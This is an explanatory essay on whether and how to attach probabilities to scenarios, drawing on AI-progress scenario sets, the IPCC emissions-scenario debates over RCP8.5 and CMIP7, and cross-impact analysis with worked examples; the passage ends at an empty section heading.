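A forecaster can then turn the scenarios into conditional forecasts. For example, a forecaster might give a 30% chance to slower progress, 45% to continued progress and 25% to a takeoff. If progress continues, the forecaster sees a 40% chance that AI mainly replaces workers, as in Transformation Economy, and a 60% chance that it mainly assists them, as in Augmented Growth. These two kinds of future then have probabilities of 18% and 27%. The figures are invented, but experts have given probabilities for three similar rates of progress.

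### What "plausible" means

In the OECD working paper *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) also grouped their scenarios by rate of progress. They described four classes of scenario and illustrated each with the length of coding task that AI could complete at least half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. They started from a task length of 137 minutes and a doubling time of seven months.

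| Class | Assumption about task length | Task length in mid-2030 | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | One more doubling, then a plateau | 4 hours | Speed of passenger aircraft after 1960 |
| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days | Discovery of antibiotics after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Each doubling takes seven months | 24 days | Computing power of chips over five decades |
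| Progress accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | More than a month | Cost of DNA sequencing, 2000 to 2020 |

The days in the table are 24 hours long, so a 24-day task is nearly 600 hours of work, or more than three months in a full-time job. The boundaries between classes are loose. Hobbs and colleagues call the 10% acceleration figure relatively arbitrary. With 30%, AI would reach that class's capabilities in 2027, and with 3%, in 2034.

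Hobbs and colleagues warn that the four scenarios, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, do not cover every possibility. Progress could be rapid until 2027 and then stop, or AI could become excellent at digital work while robots barely improve. Defining each scenario by the level that AI reaches at the end of 2030 would account for changes in speed. Uneven abilities would still need a rule, such as classifying AI by its performance on cognitive tasks alone.

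Hobbs and colleagues consider all four classes plausible, meaning that the evidence is too weak to discount any of them. In its 2023 set, the Government Office for Science used "plausible" for scenarios that the experts it spoke to generally felt could happen. Both definitions imply only that a scenario's probability is not negligible, and neither specifies whether the minimum is 1% or 10%. Someone who gives each OECD class 25% can agree that all four are plausible, as can someone who gives one class 94% and the others 2% each, and almost any outcome would be consistent with the claim.

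The paper does contain some information about relative likelihood. Hobbs and colleagues asked nine experts in interviews what they expected AI to be able to do by 2030. The answers matched the classes in which progress slows or continues, although the experts thought a wide range of outcomes possible. This gives a rough ranking, with the two middle classes more likely than the extremes, which would have been a natural starting point for probabilities.

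### The case against probabilities

Scenario planners have reasons for not assigning probabilities to their scenarios. GO-Science says that scenarios are for deep uncertainty, in which people do not know even the range of possible outcomes. In its view, more data and calculation cannot resolve this uncertainty. The experts in the OECD study had little confidence in their own predictions, disagreed widely, and pointed to the possibility of developments that nobody has thought of yet. Turning such opinions into a figure like 27% would suggest a precision they lack.

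Planners also worry that if one scenario has a probability of 60%, officials may prepare for it and ignore the rest. Montgomery and Nelson (2020), in *The Rise of the Futurists*, argue that people tend to round small probabilities down to zero. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, US agencies had warnings that terrorists might use aircraft as weapons but did not act on them, because they thought such a plot was highly unlikely.

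The sociologist Lee Clarke calls the alternative possibilistic thinking, which concentrates on an event's consequences instead of its probability. Montgomery and Nelson give the example of Dark Winter, a 2001 exercise that simulated a smallpox attack on the United States. It revealed that hospitals could not handle a surge of patients and that state and federal authorities would clash over policy. Those weaknesses were worth knowing even if such an attack was very unlikely. Similarly, the Centre for Future Generations decided against likelihoods because it wanted policymakers to consider each future and the decisions that lead to it.

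But readers don't treat scenarios equally just because the probabilities are left out, and may focus on the most vivid one instead of the most likely. Montgomery and Nelson warn that decision-makers often fixate on one scenario even when they have several, and that frightening stories lead them to neglect probability altogether. They cite Nancy Kanwisher's finding that 90% of RAND's nuclear war scenarios in 1960 began with a surprise attack on the United States, which was a very unlikely way for a war to start. Kanwisher argues that planning for such an attack put nuclear weapons on hair-trigger alert, which made an accidental war more likely.

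### Weights without numbers

Anyone who divides money or attention among scenarios has to weight them. Suppose spending £100 million on retraining now would save £1 billion in a future like Transformation Economy and nothing in any other. The spending pays for itself on average if that future is more than 10% likely. An official who rejects the plan as too expensive is acting as if the probability were lower, even if nobody has written down a figure.

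The UK's health department has already weighted the scenarios in this way. According to GO-Science, it took high AI capability as given and used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. It reasoned that advanced AI's existence was not in doubt and that the question for health care was how to use it. This gave the two slower scenarios no weight in the exercise. The choice may well be right, but without a stated probability it is hard to compare with a forecast.

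An official who spends equal time on each of the five UK scenarios still gives some trajectories more weight than others. Two scenarios describe slower progress, two describe continued progress and one describes a takeoff, so the official's time is split 40%, 40% and 20%.

The planners' best answer is that some policies work in every scenario, so choosing them doesn't require probabilities. The Government Office for Science identified three such "low regret" areas in its 2023 scenarios: reducing bias in AI, teaching people to use it safely, and strengthening international collaboration. This answer doesn't cover policies that help in one scenario and do harm in another. The office acknowledges such a trade-off over open models, which speed up innovation but also give criminals access to powerful AI. Banning them might prevent the cyberattacks in the Open Frontier scenario, but could do more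 harm than good in a world like Slow Burn, where defences mostly keep up.

Preparing for the worst case doesn't avoid the problem, because the worst case depends on which scenarios the writers included. It can also lead to serious mistakes. Montgomery and Nelson point to the "one percent doctrine", under which US officials treated a 1% chance of a threat as a certainty, and blame it for the excessive alarm about Iraq's weapons programmes.

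Many decisions don't require a precise figure, so the objection about false precision is weaker than it looks. In the retraining example, the official only has to know whether the probability is above 10%. A range of 15% to 40% answers that question. If the range is 3% to 30%, the official can't tell, but does learn that better evidence about job losses would be valuable. Deep uncertainty is therefore a good reason to give wide ranges, at least for outcomes that forecasters can define. The case for giving no figures at all is stronger for the 2040 outlooks that GO-Science attaches to its scenarios, because the important variables may be different by then. Climate scientists have had much the same argument about emissions scenarios.

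Planners who reject probabilities for whole scenarios can still give percentiles for single variables. The Centre for Future Generations came close to doing so when it estimated AI's score in each scenario on RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research ability. In its Takeoff scenario, which ends in superintelligence, the score for the end of 2025 was 1.21. That was also the median forecast on Metaculus, so the scenario started at about the 50th percentile on this measure.

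### The scenarios and events so far

Nobody appears to have published a systematic comparison of the 2023 UK scenarios with events. Some parts can already be checked, though the scenarios describe 2030. Sixteen of the original 32 combinations included the low extreme for capability, AI that only responds to requests, but according to GO-Science, AI systems were operating with high autonomy by 2026. GO-Science cites a finding by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that the length of coding tasks AI could complete half the time grew from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026.

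In AI Disappoints, one of the 2023 scenarios, progress is slow and investors look elsewhere. Capital spending by the largest technology companies instead more than doubled between 2023 and 2025. Although GO-Science treats judgements of likelihood as outside its scope, it replaced the scenario with Slow Burn on the grounds that AI is unlikely to disappoint conclusively.

The OECD's stalling class went out of date even faster. Hobbs and colleagues used information up to October 2025 and projected a 4-hour plateau for 2030 in that class. METR's figure reached 12 hours in February 2026, the month they published. At a doubling every seven months, growth from 137 minutes to 12 hours would have taken about 17 months, longer than it did, so coding ability was also ahead of the class in which progress merely continues. METR's tasks are easier to check than most office work, and other abilities may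 be improving more slowly. Even so, GO-Science cites early signs from April 2026 that AI can complete coding tasks that take people weeks, while its slowest trajectory has AI completing tasks that take days in 2030. A forecaster who had given probabilities to these classes would now have to shift some probability towards faster progress.

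## Climate emissions scenarios and the dispute over their probabilities

How far the planet warms by 2100 depends partly on how much greenhouse gas people emit, which depends on population, wealth, technology and policy. Because future emissions are uncertain, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, has used scenarios. For the IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* (2000), six modelling teams turned four storylines (A1, A2, B1 and B2) into 40 scenarios without climate policies. The A1 storyline, for example, had a version in which fossil fuels dominate, one in which they mostly disappear and one in between.

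The IPCC described all 40 scenarios as equally valid and gave none of them a probability. It warned that the number of scenarios reaching a given level of emissions did not represent the likelihood of that level, and advised against constructing a best estimate from the set. In 2001 it used the scenarios to project warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C between 1990 and 2100, up from its previous range of 0.8 to 3.5°C. Readers could not tell from the new range how likely warming near the top of it was.

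### The exchange of 2001

The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected in the journal Nature that May, arguing in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (Schneider, 2001) that combating global warming requires first assessing how likely it is. Two months later, Grübler and Nakićenović (2001) answered in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* that researchers should study all the potential outcomes rather than try to guess the most likely one. Nakićenović had co-edited the IPCC's report on the scenarios.

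The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) summarises both sides' reasons. Schneider's side argued that decision-makers would assign probabilities anyway, and would do it worse than experts, who have techniques for controlling known biases. The other side argued that researchers disagree about the models, so a probability elicited from experts may misrepresent how uncertain the future is. Lempert and colleagues (2004) accepted that probabilities are a powerful tool for managing risk, but wanted the IPCC to consider decision-making methods that work even when experts disagree about the probabilities.

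### Equal weights

Later in July 2001, Wigley and Raper's *Interpretation of High Projections for Global-Mean Warming* supplied the probabilities that the IPCC had withheld. They treated 35 of the scenarios as equally likely, since the IPCC had given no reason to prefer any. They combined each scenario with 25 values of climate sensitivity (the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide) and five values for each of three less important uncertainties. They then ran a simple climate model for all 109,375 combinations.

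The median warming from 1990 to 2100 was 3.1°C, and 90% of the runs fell between 1.7 and 4.9°C. Only 0.6% exceeded the IPCC's upper figure of 5.8°C, since warming that high required both very high emissions and a very sensitive climate. The result is a conditional forecast because every scenario assumed that governments would do nothing to limit climate change. Wigley and Raper thought rapid warming would probably prompt governments to act.

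The IPCC later called the equal weights the most controversial assumption in the study. The result of equal weighting depends on how the scenario writers divided up the future. The IPCC sorted its scenarios into six groups, three in the A1 family and one in each of the other three families. If the six groups are equally likely, A1 has a probability of 50% and its fossil-intensive group 17%. If the four families are equally likely, those figures fall to 25% and 8%. If the 35 separate scenarios are weighted equally, a modelling team could raise the probability assigned to a storyline by running another version of it.

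Wigley and Raper found that uncertainty about emissions affected warming about as much as uncertainty about climate sensitivity. They tried two distributions for climate sensitivity, and median warming moved only from 3.2 to 3.0°C. They weighted the scenarios equally throughout, although they said this assumption needed further investigation. They also suspected that some high-emissions scenarios overstated future warming by ignoring likely controls on ozone pollution. Giving those scenarios less weight would make 5.8°C even less likely, so their conclusion that it was improbable is fairly safe, but the exact figure of 0.6% has little support.

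### How RCP8.5 became "business as usual"

The next generation of scenarios included RCP8.5, where RCP stands for Representative Concentration Pathway. The number is the radiative forcing that the pathway reaches by 2100, in watts per square metre above the pre-industrial level. Radiative forcing is the change that greenhouse gases and other influences cause in the balance between the energy reaching the Earth and the energy leaving it. In the accompanying story, the population is large, incomes grow slowly and energy efficiency improves only modestly.

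*High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble* (Sarofim, Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers meant RCP8.5 to represent the top 10% of the scenarios available in 2007. This did not give it a 10% chance of happening, because nobody had designed those scenarios to be equally likely. If modellers write many high-emissions scenarios because they find them interesting, the 90th percentile of published scenarios rises even if high emissions have become no more likely.

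RCP8.5 nevertheless became a standard forecast of a world that fails to act. *The high-emissions 'RCP8.5' global warming scenario* (Hausfather, 2019) noted that a sizeable share of recent climate impact studies used it, and that people often called it "business as usual". The word "baseline" may have added to the confusion. *Probabilistic projections of baseline twenty-first century CO2 emissions* (Srikrishnan, Guan and colleagues, 2022) explains that modellers originally used the word for a run without any climate policy. It can also mean a future in which present policies continue. Those two futures diverged as countries adopted climate policies and clean energy became cheaper.

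Hausfather and Peters (2020), in *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, asked researchers to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome. Critics of RCP8.5 objected especially that it required coal's share of the energy supply to rise far above what current trends suggested. Scientific American also reported a political concern that unreasonable scenarios could make the goals of the Paris Agreement seem less achievable than they are.

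Some climate scientists were unimpressed. Gavin Schmidt was content to drop the term "business as usual" but didn't think the change was very substantive (*BAU wow wow*, Gavin 2020). Mann responded more sharply in *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (2020). He noted that Hausfather had recently argued for about 3°C of warming under business as usual, compared with the 3 to 5°C that people typically cited.

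According to Srikrishnan and colleagues, Schwalm and colleagues defended RCP8.5 on the grounds that it closely tracked recent total emissions and remained useful to mid-century. But the match came from emissions from land-use change, not from fossil fuels. It is also weak evidence about 2100, because emissions pathways take decades to separate.

A better defence of RCP8.5 is that a scenario can be useful without being likely. Strong forcing in a climate model produces a signal that stands out from natural variability. The simulated climate also passes through 2, 3 and 4°C of warming, so researchers can study the damage at each temperature and use a separate forecast to estimate whether and when the world will reach it. This defence doesn't cover impact studies that report what will happen "by 2080 under business as usual", because they rely on RCP8.5 for both the date and the likelihood.

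### Placing the pathways on a probability scale

By the time of this dispute, climate modellers were moving to the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), five storylines that range from sustainable development (SSP1) to growth fuelled by coal, oil and gas (SSP5). A label such as SSP5-8.5 combines a storyline with a level of forcing. SSP5-8.5 reaches about the same forcing as RCP8.5, but with a small, rich population instead of a large, poor one. The class of scenarios with forcing of about 8.5 watts per square metre therefore contains very different stories.

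The SSPs also came without probabilities, but other researchers have since compared them with probabilistic projections. Sarofim and colleagues started from 10,000 equally probable emissions paths, based on experts' estimates of future population, economic growth and emissions per unit of output. The experts took possible climate policies into account. Sarofim and colleagues then ran each path through a simple climate model with 1,001 settings, all consistent with past observations, and counted how many of the roughly ten million runs exceeded each level of forcing.

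Annual carbon dioxide emissions in SSP5-8.5 reach 126 billion tonnes in 2100. Only three of the 10,000 paths were higher, which puts the scenario at the 99.97th percentile for emissions in that year. For three of the pathways, the table gives the chance of exceeding the pathway's emissions and the chance of exceeding the forcing level in its name.

| Chance of exceeding | SSP2-4.5 | SSP3-7.0 | SSP5-8.5 |
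|---|---|---|---|
| Its carbon dioxide emissions in 2100 | 66% | 1.2% | 0.03% |
| Its named forcing in 2100 | 68% | 7.2% | 0.5% |
| Its named forcing in 2150 | 65% | 22% | 6.9% |
| Its named forcing in 2300 | 62% | 32% | 20% |

Forcing of 8.5 watts per square metre in 2100 is nearly 18 times as likely as emissions above those of SSP5-8.5. Lower emissions can lead to the same forcing if natural systems absorb less carbon than expected or release more methane. A critic who says the scenario's coal use is not credible and a defender who worries about its climate can both be right, because they are judging different variables. The time horizon also matters, since an outcome whose probability looks negligible in 2100 has a one-in-fifteen chance by 2150.

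Sarofim and colleagues therefore want to keep an 8.5-watt scenario for studying damage and the climate after 2100, but they don't recommend planning around it. Someone deciding how high to build a sea wall might do better to prepare for 6 watts, which has a 25% chance by 2100, since building too high also costs money.

SSP5-8.5 also looks extreme under other methods. Huard, Fyke and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the likelihood of GHG concentration scenarios*, compared the pathways with probabilistic simulations from four models and judged SSP5-8.5 unlikely after mid-century. Srikrishnan and colleagues fitted a simple model to two centuries of data on population, output and emissions, and both SSP5-8.5 and SSP3-7.0 fell well outside their projections. However, their model assumes no return to older technologies, such as a revival of coal, so it can't be used to estimate how unlikely such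 a revival is. Sarofim and colleagues also advise scepticism about the tails of their own distribution, and a probability based on three paths in 10,000 is imprecise.

The estimated probabilities have also changed a great deal. About 15 years earlier, Sokolov and colleagues projected a median warming of 5.1°C and put the 95th percentile of forcing in 2100 at around 11.6 watts. By those figures, RCP8.5 was not extreme. The estimated chance of exceeding 8.5 watts has since fallen from more than 10% to about 0.5%, partly because the earlier projection assumed no climate policy and the later estimate does not. Still, Grübler and Nakićenović had some reason for caution, because a projection like this, if adopted by the IPCC, could have strengthened the case for treating RCP8.5 as an ordinary future without climate policy. But researchers could also have revised a stated probability as coal use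 stopped growing and solar power became cheap, whereas the phrase "business as usual" had no date or number attached.

### The scenarios of 2026

The newest set has seven scenarios. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) presented their design in April, and the emissions data followed in September. The scenarios will feed into the next IPCC report, expected in 2028 or 2029 according to Utrecht University's *New global emission scenarios*.

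Van Vuuren and colleagues again give no probabilities because, they say, probabilistic projections depend on methods and subjective judgements that researchers do not widely share. But they make some judgements about likelihood. They define a plausible scenario as one with a non-negligible chance of occurring, and call the emissions of SSP5-8.5 implausible because of cheaper renewables, climate policy and recent trends. They designed the High and Very Low scenarios to have the highest and lowest plausible emissions, and expect both to be less likely than the scenarios in between. They leave more exact estimates of likelihood to later research.

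They also try to keep the Medium scenario from becoming another "business as usual". Medium freezes policies as they stood in 2025, and they state that it "should not be considered as a 'most likely' scenario". Policies will almost certainly change over 75 years, so Medium works better as a benchmark for measuring the effect of stronger or weaker policies.

*The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (Hausfather, 2026) used a simple climate model to estimate the warming in each scenario. The last column below compares the scenarios with the 10,000 expert-based paths. For this comparison, about 160 billion tonnes were added to each scenario's total to cover emissions from 2020 to 2023, and the result was then placed between the older pathways on either side of it.

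| Scenario | Carbon dioxide, 2024–2100 (billion tonnes) | Median warming in 2100 | Approximate percentile of total emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 3,820 | 3.3°C | 74th to 98th |
| Medium | 2,814 | 2.9°C | 59th to 74th |
| High-to-Low | 2,566 | 2.8°C | About 59th |
| Medium-to-Low | 1,757 | 2.3°C | 12th to 59th |
| Low | 673 | 1.8°C | 1st to 8th |
| Low-to-Negative | 384 | 1.7°C | 1st to 8th |
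| Very Low | 310 | 1.6°C | 1st to 8th |

Repeating Wigley and Raper's method and weighting the seven scenarios equally would give the last three a combined probability of 43%. The expert-based projection gives emissions that low a probability of at most 8%. The set includes so many low scenarios because governments want to know how to meet the Paris goals, which is a good reason to study them but isn't evidence that they will happen.

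In the same climate model, the new highest scenario, High, produces 3.3°C of warming by 2100, down from 4.6 to 4.9°C in the highest scenarios of the three previous generations. Only part of this drop comes from progress in cutting emissions. Hausfather estimates that SSP5-8.5 is about 1.7°C warmer than the path under current policies, and that progress accounts for about 0.7°C of the difference. The rest exists because SSP5-8.5 was never particularly likely.

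Climate scientists do give probabilities once they have fixed a scenario. Hausfather puts warming in 2100 under Medium between 2.2 and 3.9°C with 90% probability, and gives a one-in-four chance that it will exceed 4°C by 2150. These forecasts are conditional on the scenario and don't include the probability of the scenario itself. The available projections disagree about how likely High is. Its total emissions lie within the range of the expert-based paths, but above the 90% range that Srikrishnan and colleagues calculated even when they assumed abundant fossil fuels. High assumes that governments roll back their climate policies and that the growth of renewable energy slows substantially. The experts could allow for such a reversal, but Srikrishnan and colleagues' model could not, so a forecaster would have to estimate the chance of a rollback directly.

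## Cross-impact analysis

Cross-impact analysis is a family of methods for building a joint distribution of variables largely from judgements. Experts estimate how likely each event is and how it would change the chances of the others, and a calculation turns their answers into probabilities for whole scenarios. Scenarios of AI's future need these judgements because no model links variables such as takeoff speed and the quality of governance in the way that physics-based climate models link emissions to warming.

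### From a card game to a computer program

Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer devised cross-impact analysis in 1966, as Gordon (1994) recounts in *Cross-Impact Method*. It began as a game called Future, which the Kaiser Aluminum and Chemical Company gave away for its centenary. Each card described an event and its probability, and players rolled a 20-sided die to decide whether the event happened. If it did, they turned the card over and read its effects on other events, for example that event 12 became 10% more likely and event 53 became 15% less likely. At the end of the game, the events that had happened made up the scenario.

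In 1968 Gordon and Hayward turned the game into a computer program. They gave it a list of events, an initial probability for each, and a matrix of scores for how strongly each event would promote or inhibit every other. The program picked an event at random, drew a random number to decide whether it happened and, if it did, adjusted the probabilities of the others. Once it had decided every event, it had one scenario. It repeated this a thousand times, and the share of runs in which an event happened became that event's new probability. Slightly rearranged, the updating formula was:

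P′ = P + s × (t − m)/t × P × (1 − P)

Here P is the affected event's probability before the update and P′ is its probability after. The strength of the impact, s, ranges from −1 (most inhibiting) to +1 (most promoting). The forecast's deadline is t years away and the causing event occurs after m years, so a cause that occurs just before the deadline has little effect.

Gordon and Hayward chose this formula for convenience, and it limits what experts can express. Even the strongest possible impact raises the probability of a 20% event only to 36%. A forecaster who thinks the collapse of a treaty would raise the chance of an arms race from 20% to 80% can't enter that belief. The program also changed nothing when an event didn't happen. Suppose a major AI accident and strict regulation each have a 50% chance, and an accident would raise the chance of regulation to 75%. If the 50% for regulation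 already accounts for a possible accident, the chance without one must be 25%. A program that leaves it at 50% will produce regulation in 62.5% of the runs in which it decides the accident first.

Later versions corrected both faults by using odds, meaning the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. In one of Gordon's examples, an event with a 25% chance becomes 60% likely if another event happens. Its odds rise from 0.33 to 1.5, so the program multiplies them by 4.5. If other events have already cut its probability to 10%, the same multiplier raises it to 33%. The program uses a different multiplier if the other event doesn't happen.

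Simulating events in random order causes a further problem, as in Gordon's example about the chemical industry. Declining returns on conventional research had an initial probability of 20%, which should have fallen to 5% if computers took over much of the research. When Gordon made the computer event certain and reran the simulation, the result was 13%. Government intervention should have raised the probability to 40%, but the simulation gave 29%. Both results are about halfway between the initial probability and the experts' estimate, probably because in half the runs the program determines whether returns decline before it reaches the event that should affect them. A policy test based on these runs would therefore show only about half of the effect that the experts expected. Simulating events in chronological order avoids this problem, but the analyst then has to know the order.

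### Limits on a conditional probability

Some answers are impossible whatever the experts believe about the world. Suppose event A has a 50% chance and event B a 60% chance. Out of 100 possible futures, A happens in 50 and B in 60, so both must happen in at least 10. The probability of A given B therefore can't be lower than 10/60, or 17%. Both can happen in at most 50 futures, so it can't be higher than 50/60, or 83%. In general:

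(P(A) + P(B) − 1) / P(B) ≤ P(A|B) ≤ P(A) / P(B)

P(A|B) is the probability of A if B happens. Where the formula gives a limit below 0 or above 1, the limit is 0 or 1. Both limits follow from splitting the probability of A into the futures with B and those without:

P(A) = P(B) × P(A|B) + (1 − P(B)) × P(A|not B)

P(A|B) is lowest when A always happens without B, and highest when A never happens without B.

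Judgements can respect these limits and still contradict one another. In another of Gordon's examples, event 1 has a 25% chance and event 3 a 75% chance. The chance of event 3 rises to 85% if event 1 happens, while the chance of event 1 falls to 15% if event 3 happens. The first judgement implies a 21% chance that both events happen (0.25 × 0.85), and the second implies 11% (0.75 × 0.15). If learning that one event happened makes another more likely, learning that the other happened must also make the first more likely.

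### Repairing inconsistent judgements

When a judgement falls outside the limits, Gordon would return it to the experts, who may learn something by working out which of their figures was wrong. This takes time, and other developers looked for ways to correct the figures automatically. Selwyn Enzer's rule made the smallest change that restored consistency. Suppose an expert gives A 50% and B 60% but says that A can't happen if B does. The probability of A given that B doesn't happen would then have to be 125%. Enzer's rule reduces it to 100%, which raises the probability of A given B from zero to 17%.

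That repair assumes that the expert's initial probabilities were right. The expert might instead be sure that A and B exclude each other and have overestimated A, in which case it would be better to cut A to 40% or less. The rule makes the same repair in both cases, so it makes the figures coherent but not necessarily more accurate. In 1972, Murray Turoff addressed this with an interactive program that showed people what their estimates implied and let them revise the figures until they were satisfied.

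*Using cross-impact analysis for probabilistic risk assessment* (Salo, Tosoni and colleagues, 2021) recommends preventing contradictions in an expert's answers. Before each new question, a computer works out which answers are compatible with the earlier ones, and the expert chooses from that range. The drawback is that early answers restrict later ones, even if the expert has thought more carefully about the later questions.

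Roponen and Salo (2023), in *A probabilistic cross-impact methodology for explorative scenario analysis*, accept contradictory answers from experts and look for the closest coherent distribution. They illustrate the problem with an imaginary island choosing between nuclear and renewable power. Its experts' answers look reasonable, but the probabilities of all the combinations add up to 101.4%. Roponen and Salo keep the probability of each separate outcome fixed and search for scenario probabilities that minimise the squared differences from the experts' judgements about pairs. The judgement that differs most from the result is the best one to take back to the experts. But their program adds one variable at a time, so the variables added early have more influence.

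### A worked example

In an invented example, a forecaster assigns a probability of 0.4 to a fast takeoff, 0.5 to hard alignment and 0.5 to weak institutions. If the three are independent, the probability that all hold is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 10%.

But the forecaster thinks that safety methods are more likely to fail when AI changes quickly, and sets P(hard | fast) at 0.6. Companies and governments would also struggle with both problems at once, so P(weak | fast and hard) is 0.7. The chance of the combination is now 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.7, or 16.8%.

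The initial probabilities can still hold if hard alignment and weak institutions are unlikely enough in the other futures. Hard alignment has a 50% chance overall, and fast takeoffs account for 24 percentage points of it. The other 26 points must come from slow takeoffs, which have a 60% chance, so P(hard | slow) is 43%. For weak institutions, the remaining 33.2 points must come from the 76% of futures that don't combine a fast takeoff with hard alignment, so the average chance of weak institutions in those futures is 44%. Both figures are possible, but a forecaster who keeps the initial probabilities has to believe both. Someone who thinks weak institutions have a 50% chance in that 76% of futures should raise their overall probability to about 55%.

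The table gives one complete distribution that fits. It assumes that institutions are weak in half of the futures with either fast takeoff or hard alignment but not both, which leaves a 36% chance of weak institutions when takeoff is slow and alignment is easy.

| Takeoff | Alignment | Institutions | If independent | With dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Hard | Weak | 10% | 16.8% |
| Fast | Hard | Strong | 10% | 7.2% |
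| Fast | Easy | Weak | 10% | 8.0% |
| Fast | Easy | Strong | 10% | 8.0% |
| Slow | Hard | Weak | 15% | 13.0% |
| Slow | Hard | Strong | 15% | 13.0% |
| Slow | Easy | Weak | 15% | 12.2% |
| Slow | Easy | Strong | 15% | 21.8% |

The dependence between the variables makes both the best and the worst futures more likely, so a forecaster who treats the variables as independent will tend to underestimate the probability of each.

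The first row is a scenario class with a probability of 16.8%. Suppose a writer turns it into a story by adding five details, each 80% likely given the class and the details before it. The story's probability is 0.168 × 0.8⁵, or about 5.5%. If the details don't affect how the story ends, a government deciding whether to prepare for such a world should use the class's probability.

### What judgements about pairs leave open

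The 16.8% figure depends on a judgement about three variables at once. In cross-impact studies, forecasters normally judge only pairs, because the number of larger combinations grows quickly. In the table, institutions are weak in 62% of fast takeoffs and in 59.6% of futures with hard alignment. If the forecaster had supplied only these two figures and P(hard | fast), many other distributions would have fitted equally well.

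| Judgements supplied | Possible probability of fast takeoff, hard alignment and weak institutions |
|---|---|
| The three separate probabilities | 0% to 40% |
| Those and all three pairs | 8.8% to 24% |
| Those and P(weak \| fast and hard) | 16.8% |

If the probability of all three together is 24%, institutions are weak in every future with a fast takeoff and hard alignment, as they would be if the two problems together overwhelmed them. If it is 8.8%, institutions are weak in only 37% of those futures, which might happen if the combination frightened governments into acting. Both explanations fit the pairwise judgements, but they have opposite implications for how dangerous a fast takeoff is.

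Salo and colleagues use such ranges to assess the safety of nuclear waste repositories. They treat each judgement as a constraint on the joint distribution and compute the highest and lowest risk that the constraints allow. Underestimating a repository's risk is worse than overestimating it, so a regulator would plan for the highest figure. By the same reasoning, a regulator with only the pairwise judgements above would use 24%.

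Each cross-impact is a multiplier, P(A|B)/P(A), which shows how many times more likely A becomes if B happens. In the worked example, a fast takeoff multiplies the chance of hard alignment by 1.2. Hard alignment multiplies the chance of a fast takeoff by the same amount, so experts have to answer only half as many questions. The multipliers must average 1 when weighted by the probabilities of the events they depend on, so a slow takeoff has to multiply the chance of hard alignment by about 0.87.

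Roponen and Salo applied the multipliers to the future of 3D printing in the Finnish Defence Forces. Experts chose 11 variables for 2035, such as printing costs, and three outcomes for each, which gives 177,147 scenarios. The experts scored pairs of outcomes from −3 to +3, and Roponen and Salo converted the scores into multipliers from one third to three. Some scores were impossible to satisfy. For example, they implied that stable growth in the printing industry would make at least one printing-cost outcome more likely and none less likely. But the three outcomes covered every possibility, so one could become more likely only if another became less likely.

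Seven of the variables described conditions outside the armed forces. Their most likely combination had a probability of 8.6%. Multiplying the seven separate probabilities, which treats the variables as independent, gives only 1.2%, so the experts' judgements about dependence made the estimate about seven times as high.

Asking about every pair of outcomes would have required 495 judgements. The experts skipped pairs of variables that they thought gave no further information about each other once the outcomes of other variables were known. On the imaginary island, for example, nuclear power affects the need for energy storage only through the amount of renewable power. Skipping pairs matters because the work quickly becomes tedious. Gordon's older method requires 90 conditional probabilities for 10 events and 1,560 for 40, and he warned that participants might fall asleep before they finished.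 Assuming that the skipped pairs give no further information also helps to determine the joint distribution, because each such assumption rules out many distributions that would otherwise fit.

No one knows whether all this work improves forecasts. Gordon acknowledged that the method assumes people judge conditional probabilities more accurately than unconditional ones, and that nobody had shown this. The method does rule out the conjunction fallacy. Salo and colleagues suggest comparing the multipliers in old studies with what happened later, which would be a more direct test.

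### Self-consistent scenarios without probabilities

Millett (2014), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios*, writes that the first generation of scenario planners at Shell and two other organisations firmly opposed using probabilities, and that very few analysts have used cross-impact analysis. Cross-impact balance analysis (CIB), which Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle introduced in 2006, uses a cross-impact matrix without probabilities. ZIRIUS, the Stuttgart research centre where the method originated, says on its *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab* page that CIB is for systems that are too complex to analyse mentally and about which people have only qualitative knowledge.

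Experts usually score how strongly each state of one variable promotes or inhibits each state of another, on a scale from −3 to +3. To test a scenario, the analyst adds up, for each variable, the scores that each of its possible states receives from the rest of the scenario. The scenario is consistent if, for every variable, no other state has a higher total than the one in the scenario. The Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)* describes such scenarios as possible stable futures.

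Suppose that a fast takeoff promotes hard alignment by 1 and weak institutions by 2, hard alignment promotes weak institutions by 1, and weak institutions promote a fast takeoff by 1 because nobody slows it down. Each of these states also inhibits the opposite outcome by the same amount, and the opposite states have the opposite effects. In a future with a fast takeoff, hard alignment and strong institutions, weak institutions score +3 and strong ones −3, so the future is inconsistent. Only two of the eight futures are consistent, the one with all three problems and the one with none. In the invented distribution above, the six rejected futures have a combined probability of 61%.

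In a consistent scenario, therefore, the variables support one another, but that doesn't make the scenario likely. CIB can help a writer notice that a scenario needs to explain why institutions stay strong in a world that undermines them. It can't show whether the consistent scenarios have a probability of 2% or 20%.

Salo and colleagues object that the test rejects too many scenarios. In one of Weimer-Jehle's own examples, only three of 324 scenarios pass, and Salo and colleagues built matrices for which none do. An analyst who studied only the consistent scenarios could miss most of the risk. They concede that CIB users can avoid this by deliberately adding dangerous scenarios and allowing for those they leave out, but they see no principled way to check whether such additions are enough. Their objection is decisive against using the test to estimate risk, but weaker against using it to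 choose a few stories to write, since any short list leaves out most futures.

### Feedback loops

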